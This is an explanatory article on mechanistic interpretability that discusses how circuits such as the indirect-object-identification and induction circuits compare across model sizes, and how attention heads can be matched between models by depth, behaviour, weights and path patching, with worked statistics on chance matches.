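# How circuits change with model size, and what a comparison of two sizes can show

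## Circuits, model size and what a comparison involves

A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one task. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a network's internal computations step by step, researchers describe a circuit as a subgraph, meaning a selection of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on that task. They have described circuits in language models for copying repeated text, comparing years and working out which of two people received a gift. Developers usually release a language model at several sizes, so researchers can ask whether a circuit found in a small model also exists in a larger one, and whether it grows, shrinks or reorganises with size.

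A comparison of two sizes can show whether two particular models differ, but not how circuits change with scale, because the direction of the change may depend on which sizes the researcher picked. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted how many attention heads (components that move information between words) one has to disable, most important first, to destroy 80% of a model's performance on the gift task. In Pythia, a family of open models, the count was 5 at 160 million parameters, 2 at 1.4 billion and 3 at 6.9 billion. Comparing only the two smaller models would suggest that the circuit becomes more concentrated with size, while comparing only the two larger ones would suggest the opposite. These numbers come from a single-author preprint, and a difference of one head may well be noise, but comparing two sizes isn't enough to determine whether it is.

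The question matters because most of the detailed work concerns small models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses models of two layers or fewer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) works out the gift-task circuit in GPT-2 small, which has about 117 million parameters. Recent work still tends to use small models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, covers models up to 4 billion parameters and leaves open whether its findings hold for larger ones.

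An exception is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The usual tools worked, and the researchers identified 45 components near the end of the circuit that account for most of the effect. Their explanation of what the key heads compute held only partly when random letters replaced the usual answer labels. There was also no smaller circuit to compare with, because the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about chance for four options, against 68% for the large model.

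If circuits carry over from smaller models to larger ones, researchers could save a lot of computation. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method that predicts a larger model's circuit from importance scores in a smaller one, without searching the larger model for it. The predictions often worked, but they were worse for harder pairs of models.

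### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector, so the vector is always the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

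Layers contain attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position up to and including it. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight that position receives. The head then adds a transformed copy of each position's vector (the value), scaled by its weight, to the current position. Heads in the same layer work independently. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position without moving information between positions. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but researchers have found them harder to interpret than heads, and several well-known circuits consist only of heads.

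Since every component writes to the same stream, a component can read what any component in an earlier layer wrote. The computational graph has a node for each component and an edge for each such possible link, and a circuit is a subgraph of it. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use one node per component and count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and heads, but *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 edges in it on the gift task, because it uses a separate copy of each node for every token position and treats a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Counted the same way, Llama-3-8B has about 25.7 million edges.

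### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

The gift task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Performance is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the right name has the higher logit. Each sentence has a corrupted version that differs in one word and reverses the answer. For this sentence, it is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to".

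Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, and measuring how much the logit difference drops. The simplest ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, since later components may rely on the output's average value, so they replaced the output with that average instead. They computed the average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar intact but repeat no name.

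Patching replaces a component's output with the one that the same component produced on another input. It takes three runs. The first processes the clean sentence and stores every activation (the numbers each component outputs), the second does the same for its corrupted twin, and the third repeats one of these runs with a single activation swapped in from the other. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the preference for "Mary", and putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore that preference. Researchers can also patch a single edge, the connection from one component to a later one. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so they can subtract what an earlier head contributed on the clean sentence and add what it contributed on the twin, changing the input of only one later component.

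Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit C, measures the average logit difference F(C) that remains, and compares it with F(M), the value for the full model M. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues report F(M) = 3.56 and a gap |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.46, so their circuit keeps 87% of the performance. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, instead look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% when everything outside it is given activations from the corrupted twin. This is a somewhat different test, because the twin's activations push the model towards "John", while an average over unrelated names only removes the signal.

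A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two separate mechanisms that each solve the task, either one alone would pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the removed heads were random sets or whole classes, but a search for the worst case found sets where the gap between them reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, so even in the best-studied case faithfulness does not determine how big the circuit is.

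### The IOI circuit and the induction circuit

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, but it is easier to follow from input to output.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads contribute the same information by a route described below. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") attend to the second "John" and read this information. Their output changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend mainly to "Mary" instead of to both names. The name-mover heads then copy the name they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition heads send two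 signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect.

The circuit also includes negative and backup name-mover heads. Negative name-mover heads reduce the logit of the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. When a researcher disables the ordinary name-mover heads, the backup heads largely take over their function. Disabling all three name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. This makes it hard to count the important heads, since a head can look dispensable only because another replaces it.

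The induction circuit is smaller and more general. It completes a pattern of the form A B … A with B, whatever the two tokens are, and needs two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, writes into each position which token came just before it. When A appears again, the query of the second, the induction head, matches the position whose previous token was A. That position holds B, which the head copies into the output. The first head works by changing the second head's keys, so a model with a single attention layer cannot build the circuit this way.

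Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. This definition applies to models of any size, so induction heads are convenient for comparisons. Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads may drive most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more text. Their evidence is causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones, so the heads' role in large models is less certain.

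The two circuits overlap. In the IOI sentence, the token after the first "John" is "and", and the induction heads attend to it from the second "John". Copying "and" would not help with the task. The IOI circuit uses the heads' output as a pointer to the position of the first "John", so the same type of head can play different roles in different circuits.

### What "larger" means

Developers label models by their number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. This number depends on depth (the number of layers), width and the number of heads, which need not increase together. The figures below for Pythia's architecture come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), and the edge counts come from Bayat Makou and colleagues.

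| Model | Non-embedding parameters | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Graph edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 19 million | 6 | 512 | 8 | 48 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-160M | 85 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 144 | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410M | 302 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |
| Pythia-1B | 806 million | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 128 | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,209 million | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |

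Pythia-1B has more than twice the parameters of Pythia-410M but a third of the heads and an eighth of the edges. A researcher who compared only these two and found a smaller circuit in the larger model could not tell whether size contributed to the difference. By contrast, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have identical graphs and differ in width.

The edge counts depend only on the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. With L layers and n components per layer (the heads plus one MLP block), the graph has n²L(L − 1)/2 edges between components in different layers, nL from the input, nL to the output and one directly from input to output. Components in the same layer have no edges between them because Pythia runs attention and MLP blocks in parallel. Width does not affect the edge count, but it does affect how much information a node can carry. Dividing width by the number of heads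 per layer gives 64 dimensions per head in Pythia-410M and 256 in Pythia-1B, so one head in Pythia-1B can carry more.

Labels also include the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. They make up most of Pythia-70M's parameters, and Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size by the non-embedding count. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the smallest and largest models in the family, the label grows about 170-fold and the non-embedding count about 600-fold. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5B and 1.5B models both have 336 heads, by the layer and head counts that Venkatesh lists. The smaller model has 24 layers of 14 heads, and the larger has 28 layers of 12.

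### Four claims about sameness

The statement that a circuit is the same in a larger model can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

The claim might be that the same components take part in both models. This requires a rule for matching components, because the sixth head of layer nine in one model has no natural counterpart in a model with a different number of layers and heads. Even when two models have identical graphs, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

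A looser claim is that both models run the same algorithm, whichever heads carry out each step. In the IOI task, this would mean that both detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other. Tigges and colleagues report this kind of agreement across several Pythia sizes. Circuits can perform the same computation even when their wiring differs a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from the same model with rarer or more common words as input and got different sets of edges, which did the same job when swapped. Models can also share some structure but use different procedures. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of these did not attend to the two names, which hints that the procedure differs.

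A circuit's size also depends on the unit used to measure it. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1% of its pairs of head and token position. A circuit can gain heads from one model to the next while its share of the graph falls, so whether it grew depends on which measure is used.

The last claim is about stability, or how far a circuit stays the same when something other than model size varies. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and found that circuits in larger models kept more of their components from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. Venkatesh compared easy and hard factual questions and asked whether the same heads ranked highest for both. One could also retrain the model from another random seed, or repeat the circuit search on new sentences. A circuit might be stable under one of these changes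 but not another, so anyone claiming that larger models have more stable circuits has to state what varied.

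## Matching attention heads and other components across models

To compare which components two models use for a task, researchers need a rule for pairing heads in one model with heads in the other. They usually label heads by position, as in "layer 3, head 1", but sharing a label doesn't mean that heads in different models correspond. Researchers can instead pair heads by depth, attention pattern, output, causal effect or weights. Any one of these criteria can pair heads that do different jobs, so a convincing match needs more than one.

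### Why head indices do not carry over

Every head in a layer computes its output separately, and the layer adds these outputs to the residual stream:

layer output = A₁V₁O₁ + A₂V₂O₂ + … + A_H V_H O_H

Here A_h holds the attention weights of head h, V_h holds the values it moves, and O_h is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to this head. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping heads 1 and 5, along with all their weights, doesn't change the function the model computes. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity and notes that the heads in each layer can be reordered independently of other layers. A layer with 12 heads has about 479 million equivalent orderings. The order of the layers is fixed, because each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

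Which head in a layer ends up performing a function depends on the random initial weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that there is no reason to expect layer 3, head 1 to perform the same function in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For each head, they used the attention weights to compute a number that helps detect when a model is making something up. Across the 1,024 shared positions, the correlation between the two models was 0.04. At layer 30, head 13, the number was close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B and close to zero in Mistral-7B. This shows that a shared index can be of little use for matching heads in practice. It doesn't isolate the effect of head order, because the comparison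 covers a single feature in two models from different companies, and functions may have moved between layers as well as within them.

Comparing circuits by their heads' labels (layer and head number) can be misleading even when the overlap can be computed. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads. If a researcher finds a circuit of 20 heads in each, the baseline for comparison is two random sets of 20 labels out of 384, which share about one label on average, for a Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items in either set) of about 0.03. If the circuits do match, with one head in each of the same 20 layers, each head still has only a 1 in 16 chance of having the same number as its counterpart. The circuits would then share 1.25 labels on average, and the similarity would still be about 0.03. Between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the overlap isn't defined, because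 a label such as "layer 20, head 14" exists only in the larger model.

Indices work for matching heads within a single training run because a head keeps its slot as training continues. Tigges and colleagues could therefore compare a model's circuit at different checkpoints. Researchers now tend to avoid indices when comparing different models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which studies how models make verbs agree with subjects in several languages, compares the languages within each model and never compares head positions across architectures or checkpoints.

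One apparent exception is a small set of "universal heads" that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes at similar positions in all the Llama models it covers and in two Qwen models, usually among the last heads of the first or second layer. The symmetry argument doesn't explain this. Shared ancestry may explain part of the pattern, because a model built from another by pruning or further training would keep its heads in the same places. Universal heads wouldn't help much in matching task circuits, because ablating them damages many tasks at once and often makes the model repeat itself or produce degenerate text.

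### Relative depth

The simplest substitute for an index is a head's relative depth, its layer number divided by the number of layers:

relative depth = ℓ / L

Layer 6 of 12 and layer 12 of 24 both have a relative depth of 0.5. Relative depth can be calculated from the architecture alone, so it works for any two models, and it applies to MLP blocks as well as heads. Each layer has only one MLP block, so two models with the same number of layers have a one-to-one pairing of blocks. Paired blocks may not do the same thing, and this is hard to check because MLP blocks are harder to interpret than heads.

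Relative depth can match only groups of heads. A tenth of the depth of Pythia-160M contains about 14 heads, and a tenth of the depth of Pythia-410M contains about 38. Relative depth doesn't determine which of the 38 corresponds to a given one of the 14.

The groups may not match well either. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. For each head, they multiplied the attention each token received by the size of the vector the head wrote from it, then calculated the head's share of the model's total. Because heads in different models have no correspondence, they averaged these shares within ten bins of relative depth to get a profile of each model. Profiles of the same model computed on separate halves of the documents had a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with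 0.37 for profiles of models with different architectures. So models share some tendency in where their heads are most active, but most of the profile is specific to the model. The profile measures how much heads contribute, not what they do, so particular functions could match better or worse than this.

### What a head attends to and what it writes

A behavioural score ignores where a head is and measures what it does on a chosen input. For scores based on attention, researchers often use a text of T random tokens followed by the same T tokens again. Let A_h(i, j) be the weight that head h gives to position j when it computes its output at position i. The score is the average weight on the position d steps back:

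S_d(h) = average over i of A_h(i, i − d)

The choice of d determines which type of head the score detects. With d = 1 it is a previous-token score, with d = T a duplicate-token score, and with d = T − 1 an induction score. If the sequence repeats every 50 tokens (T = 50), the token at position 60 first appeared at position 10. An induction head at position 60 attends to position 11, the token that came next, which is 49 positions back. An induction score of 0.9 means that the head puts 90% of its attention, on average, on the token T − 1 positions back.

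These scores apply to a model of any size, but they only measure attention, and two heads can attend to the same token and write different things. To test what a name-mover head writes, Tigges and colleagues use a copy score. They take the vector for a name after the first MLP block, pass it through the weights that determine the head's output, and convert the result into logits. The score is the proportion of names tested whose own logit is among the five highest. This simulates a head that gives the name all its attention, so a head can have a high copy score even if it never attends to names in real sentences. It is therefore safer to use both kinds of score than either one alone.

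The copy-suppression score applies to heads that lower the logits of words already in the text. It measures how much of a head's effect comes from this behaviour. Researchers first remove everything else the head does. For each earlier token, they keep only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and they do this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point. They call the resulting change in the model's predictions D₁. They then replace the head's whole output with its average and call that change D₂. Both are KL divergences, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The score is

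copy-suppression score = 1 − D₁ / D₂

A score of 1 means copy suppression accounts for the head's entire effect on the predictions. The calculation averages over ordinary web text, so it describes what the head does in general.

A head's general function doesn't determine its role in a particular task. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on the indirect object identification (IOI) task by lowering the logit of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that heads of the same type improve performance in the Pythia models. The Pythia models already strongly predict both names when these heads act, and the heads mostly suppress the name that appears more often, which is the wrong answer. A researcher who matched heads by copy suppression alone would therefore pair heads that hurt performance in GPT-2 small with heads that improve it in Pythia.

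Scores from different studies may not be comparable. For successor heads, which make "Wednesday" more likely after "Tuesday", Tigges and colleagues had to write their own version of the score because the original code wasn't public.

### Causal effect under path patching

Path patching extends the patching of single edges. It measures how much one head (the sender) affects the output through chosen later components (the receivers), using a clean sentence and its corrupted twin:

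1. Store the activations from both sentences, as in ordinary patching.
2. Run the clean sentence again with every head fixed at its stored value, except the sender, which takes its value from the corrupted twin. Record what the receivers compute.
3. Run the clean sentence once more with the recorded values in the receivers, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

Researchers start with the heads that directly affect the logits, then treat those heads as receivers and look for the heads that affect them. This gives each head an effect size at a particular step of the task. Logit differences vary between models, so Tigges and colleagues divide the effect of the heads they have classified by the total effect of all heads on the same receivers.

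A large effect does not show what a head does. Tigges and colleagues therefore counted a head as belonging to a type only if it scored above 10% on the behavioural test for that type and ablating it lowered the logit difference. For S-inhibition heads, which reduce the name-movers' attention to the wrong name, they also predicted that removing the information the heads carry about position, but not about the token itself, would lower the logit difference, reduce the name-movers' attention to the correct name and increase their attention to the wrong one. A head that meets all three predictions is a much better match than one known only to have a large effect.

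A small effect can also be misleading, because other heads may compensate, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small. If backup heads are stronger in a larger model, the same type of head will seem less important there even if it normally does the same work. Path patching results also depend on the sentences the researcher chose, so a match on one task may not hold on another.

### Similarity of weights

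Weights are attractive for matching because they don't depend on any input. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but a head can write to only 64 of them at most (a 64-dimensional subspace), and its queries, keys and values each read from a subspace of the same size. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two such subspaces overlap:

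PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_m

θ₁ is the smallest angle between any direction in the first subspace and any direction in the second. θ₂ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used, and so on up to θₘ, where m is the dimension of the subspaces. The score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and m if they are identical. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream score 64²/768, or about 5.3, on average, so only a score clearly above that suggests a connection.

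Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by this overlap and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles in the IOI task. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one, since 36 of the 144 heads had known roles. The projection kernel averaged 0.395, against 0.265 for an older weight-based score. It also scored higher than the older method in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. The projection kernel is informative, but far from enough to identify a circuit. Its high scores miss some links that causal tests had established in GPT-2 small, such as those from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads.

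The more basic problem is that these comparisons are all between heads in one model. Overlap is undefined between a subspace of a 768-dimensional residual stream and a subspace of a 1,024-dimensional one. Even if the widths were equal, each training run develops its own coordinates for the residual stream, so a direction that represents one thing in the first model may represent something else in the second. Researchers would first have to align the two spaces, which is part of matching representations.

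Researchers can compare how heads connect within each model. In GPT-2 small, the output subspaces of previous-token heads overlap strongly with the key subspaces of induction heads, as the induction circuit requires. Finding the same pair of connected head types in a second model would support a match without directly comparing the two models' weights. This is harder in many recent models because several heads share keys and values, so they get identical overlap scores.

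### Criteria for calling two heads the same

Trott groups such evidence under five criteria, which he calls axes of correspondence. He tested them on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads.

| Criterion | What the models have in common | Result for 1-back heads in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do the same job, wherever they are | Similar attention at all four sizes; Trott did not test causal effects |
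| Position | The same layer or relative depth | Limited agreement, even between seeds |
| Development | Emergence at a similar point in training | Strong agreement between seeds and sizes |
| Relation | The same connections to other components | Trott did not test this |
| Configuration | The same region or structure in the space of weights | Trott did not test this |

Trott argues that function is probably the only strictly necessary criterion. The other criteria add confidence and let researchers describe how two circuits with the same function differ. Induction heads are unusually good candidates for a match by these standards because they appear in models of many sizes, develop in similar ways during training, tend to have similar relative positions, and are connected to previous-token heads by definition.

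For the test, Trott used nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints, on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Each head's score was the attention score S_d with d = 1, computed on the stories' sentences rather than on repeated random tokens. In every size, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Over training, the highest score in each model followed nearly the same curve, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. The location of the highest-scoring heads was much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. Since those models differ only in their seed, a change of layer between two sizes may not be due to size.

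In larger models, the scores also started rising earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The higher peak may be partly an artefact, because Trott tracked the highest score of any head. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-70M has 48, so the larger model would tend to have a higher maximum even if its heads were no better at attending to the previous token. The close correlations between training curves are also weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly.

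The most important limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that attention to the previous token is necessary for a head to function as a 1-back head but doesn't prove that the model uses the head that way. If function is the one necessary criterion for matching heads, a match based on attention alone hasn't yet met it.

### When the right pattern is in the wrong heads

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested how much this matters. Xu took the attention patterns that define the head types in the original IOI circuit and looked for heads with those patterns in three other models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu then removed the heads to see whether the models needed them for four tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as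 the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

Each head type had a numerical screen. For name-movers on the IOI task, Xu divided the attention from the last position to the correct name by the attention to whichever mention of the wrong name received more:

name-mover selectivity = attention to correct name / highest attention to wrong name

Xu then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their averages and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy is the proportion of 500 prompts on which the correct name had the highest logit of all tokens. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the changes in percentage points. For the two screens with random removals, the mean and standard deviation of the changes they caused are in brackets.

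| Heads removed (IOI task) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five top name-movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Five top S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Pythia 1B has a head that attends to the correct name about 20 times as strongly as to the wrong one, the clearest name-mover pattern in any of the three models. Removing that head and the four next-best candidates didn't hurt accuracy, but removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminated it. Someone who matched Pythia 1B to GPT-2 small by attention pattern would have wrongly concluded that Pythia depended on name-movers in the same way.

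The ten random removals don't include a control for the previous-token heads on this task, so the figure of −82 might simply mean that removing a group of early heads breaks the model. This is less likely because removing the same heads from Pythia 1B had no effect on its accuracy at another task, choosing a later year. The damage is therefore at least specific to some tasks.

The name-movers do appear to have some effect. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 when only the S-inhibition heads were removed. Removing both also moved the average logit difference from +4.00 to −0.47, which means the model slightly preferred the wrong name on average. This looks like redundancy, much as in GPT-2 small. The name-movers seem dispensable until the S-inhibition heads are removed.

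The choice of measure also affects whether a head appears to matter. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged, because the right name still came first, though by a much smaller margin. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that these heads had no function in that model.

In the task about cities, the screen chose heads that made performance worse. Removing Pythia 1B's five best candidates raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the cities. When Xu excluded such heads and screened again, removing the new top five lowered accuracy by 16 points, as expected if the model uses those heads. The same correction failed in OLMo 1B, where the excluded heads included the ones needed for the task.

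Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same most important head type with a similar effect size. This is somewhat overstated, because on the task about cities, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points. The study is also a single-author preprint with one trained model of each kind, so a different seed might change which head type matters most. All three models use about 1 billion parameters per token, so that number can't explain the differences between them. The differences could come from architecture, training data or chance, any of which could also produce similar differences between a small model from one family and a large model from another.

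### Chance matches and how to guard against them

Larger models usually have more heads, so a screen is more likely to find a match by accident. Suppose a model contains no induction heads, but each of its heads has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others. With N heads, the expected number of false matches is 0.01 × N, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^N.

| Model | Heads | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
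|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1.4 | 76% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 1.3 | 72% |

A researcher who compared the first two models would probably find a "matching" head in both and might report that the larger one has more of them, but neither finding would be meaningful. Between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the same error would make the head type seem rarer in the larger model, because that model has fewer heads.

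Heads in a trained model aren't independent. If they tend to pass or fail together, the expected number of false matches stays the same, but the chance of at least one is lower because the false matches come in clusters. The 1% is also an assumption, and the true rate may differ between models. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. By Xu's count, these make up 43% of the heads in Pythia-160M, 58% in Pythia-410M and 78% in OLMo 1B. A fixed threshold is therefore unlikely to be equally strict in every model. Tigges and colleagues concede that thresholds can be arbitrary but defend theirs as consistently applied. That defense works well for checkpoints of one model but less well for models with different numbers of heads.

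Taking the highest-scoring heads instead of setting a threshold doesn't solve the problem. A rule that selects the top five always returns five heads, even in a model that has none of the right type. A fixed number of heads is also a different share of each model's total. The top 20 are 14% of the heads in Pythia-160M and 5% of those in Pythia-410M.

A better approach is to calibrate the threshold for each model, using scores that could only be high by accident. For induction heads, researchers could recompute the attention score with 20 wrong values of d, leaving out those that correspond to other known head types and those next to the right value. They would then set the threshold at the highest score that any head in the model reaches with any of these wrong values. If the right value were no different from the wrong ones, the chance of any head passing would be only about 1 in 21. This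 method automatically sets a stricter threshold for models with more heads, and it doesn't assume that heads are independent.

The other safeguard is a causal test. If 5% of unrelated heads passed this test by chance, independently of their attention scores, 0.05% would pass both the test and the original 1% threshold. The expected number of false matches would fall to 0.07 in the 144-head model and 0.19 in the 384-head model, and the chance of at least one would fall to 7% and 17%.

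The causal test needs its own control in each model, because some layers are fragile. When Xu removed the five heads that best fitted the pattern for continuing sequences in OLMo 1B, all of them in the first layer, accuracy dropped by 81 points. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, so most of the drop had little to do with which heads were removed. Xu also recommends removing the selected heads one at a time to separate heads that help from heads that hurt. Given the redundancy in Pythia 1B, it also makes sense to remove suspected backups together before concluding that a matched head has no role in the larger model.

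## Matching whole circuits by algorithm, intervention and representation

Two models may solve a task the same way even when no head in one has a clear counterpart in the other. Researchers can test for this by comparing whole circuits. They can check whether both models follow the same steps, whether changing the same intermediate quantity changes both models' answers in the same way, or whether the models encode similar information. The last check gives the weakest evidence, because two models can encode the same information and use it differently.

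### The same steps in different heads

To match circuits by algorithm, a researcher draws a small causal graph whose nodes are roles instead of heads. In the graph Tigges and colleagues use for the IOI task in Pythia, induction and duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads, which feed the name-movers. The name-movers and copy-suppression heads then act on the logits, but the copy-suppression heads don't use the S-inhibition heads' output. Any number of heads can fill a role, so the same graph can describe a model with 144 heads and a model with 384.

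After sorting heads into roles, using the behavioural scores and causal tests described above, the researcher measures how much of each step the graph accounts for. For a step that ends at a set of receivers R, the path-patching ratio is

ratio(R) = sum of |e(h → R)| over heads in the role / sum of |e(h → R)| over all heads

Here e(h → R) is the change in the logit difference when R receives head h's output from the corrupted sentence. The absolute values matter because some heads raise the logit difference and others lower it. If a name-mover adds 2.0 and another head subtracts 1.5, the net effect is 0.5, and the name-mover would account for 400% of it. With absolute values, the total is 3.5, and the name-mover accounts for 57% of it.

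The numbers in this table are invented, to show how a comparison of two models would work.

| Step | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover and copy-suppression heads → logits | 3.0 / 4.0 = 75% | 4.8 / 6.0 = 80% |
| S-inhibition heads → name-movers | 1.2 / 2.0 = 60% | 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition heads | 0.6 / 1.0 = 60% | 0.3 / 1.0 = 30% |

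Both models use the information about the repeated name in the same way, but they may get it differently. In the large model, 70% of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from heads with no known role. This shows that the graph is incomplete, but not whether those heads detect the repetition in some other way or are ordinary induction heads that the researcher failed to classify.

Even the 30% may not mean much. For this step, Tigges and colleagues count a head if its induction or duplicate-token score is above the model's average, and then check its attention pattern by hand. Some heads will be above average in any model. If 30% of them were, we would expect those heads to account for about 30% of the total effect even if the scores were unrelated to the heads' effects. A researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the role labels among the heads and recomputing the ratio.

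Noise can also make the ratio fall with size. Suppose four heads in each model fill a role and have a combined effect of 3.0, while every other head has no real effect but a measured effect of 0.005. In a model with 144 heads, the noise adds 0.7 to the denominator, so the ratio is 81%. In a model with 384 heads, it adds 1.9, so the ratio is 61%. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences for this task and found mostly high ratios at several sizes, so this noise can't have been overwhelming. Their ratio also leaves out MLP blocks, so two models could have the same ratio but differ in how much their MLP blocks contribute to the task.

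### Swapping one group of heads for another

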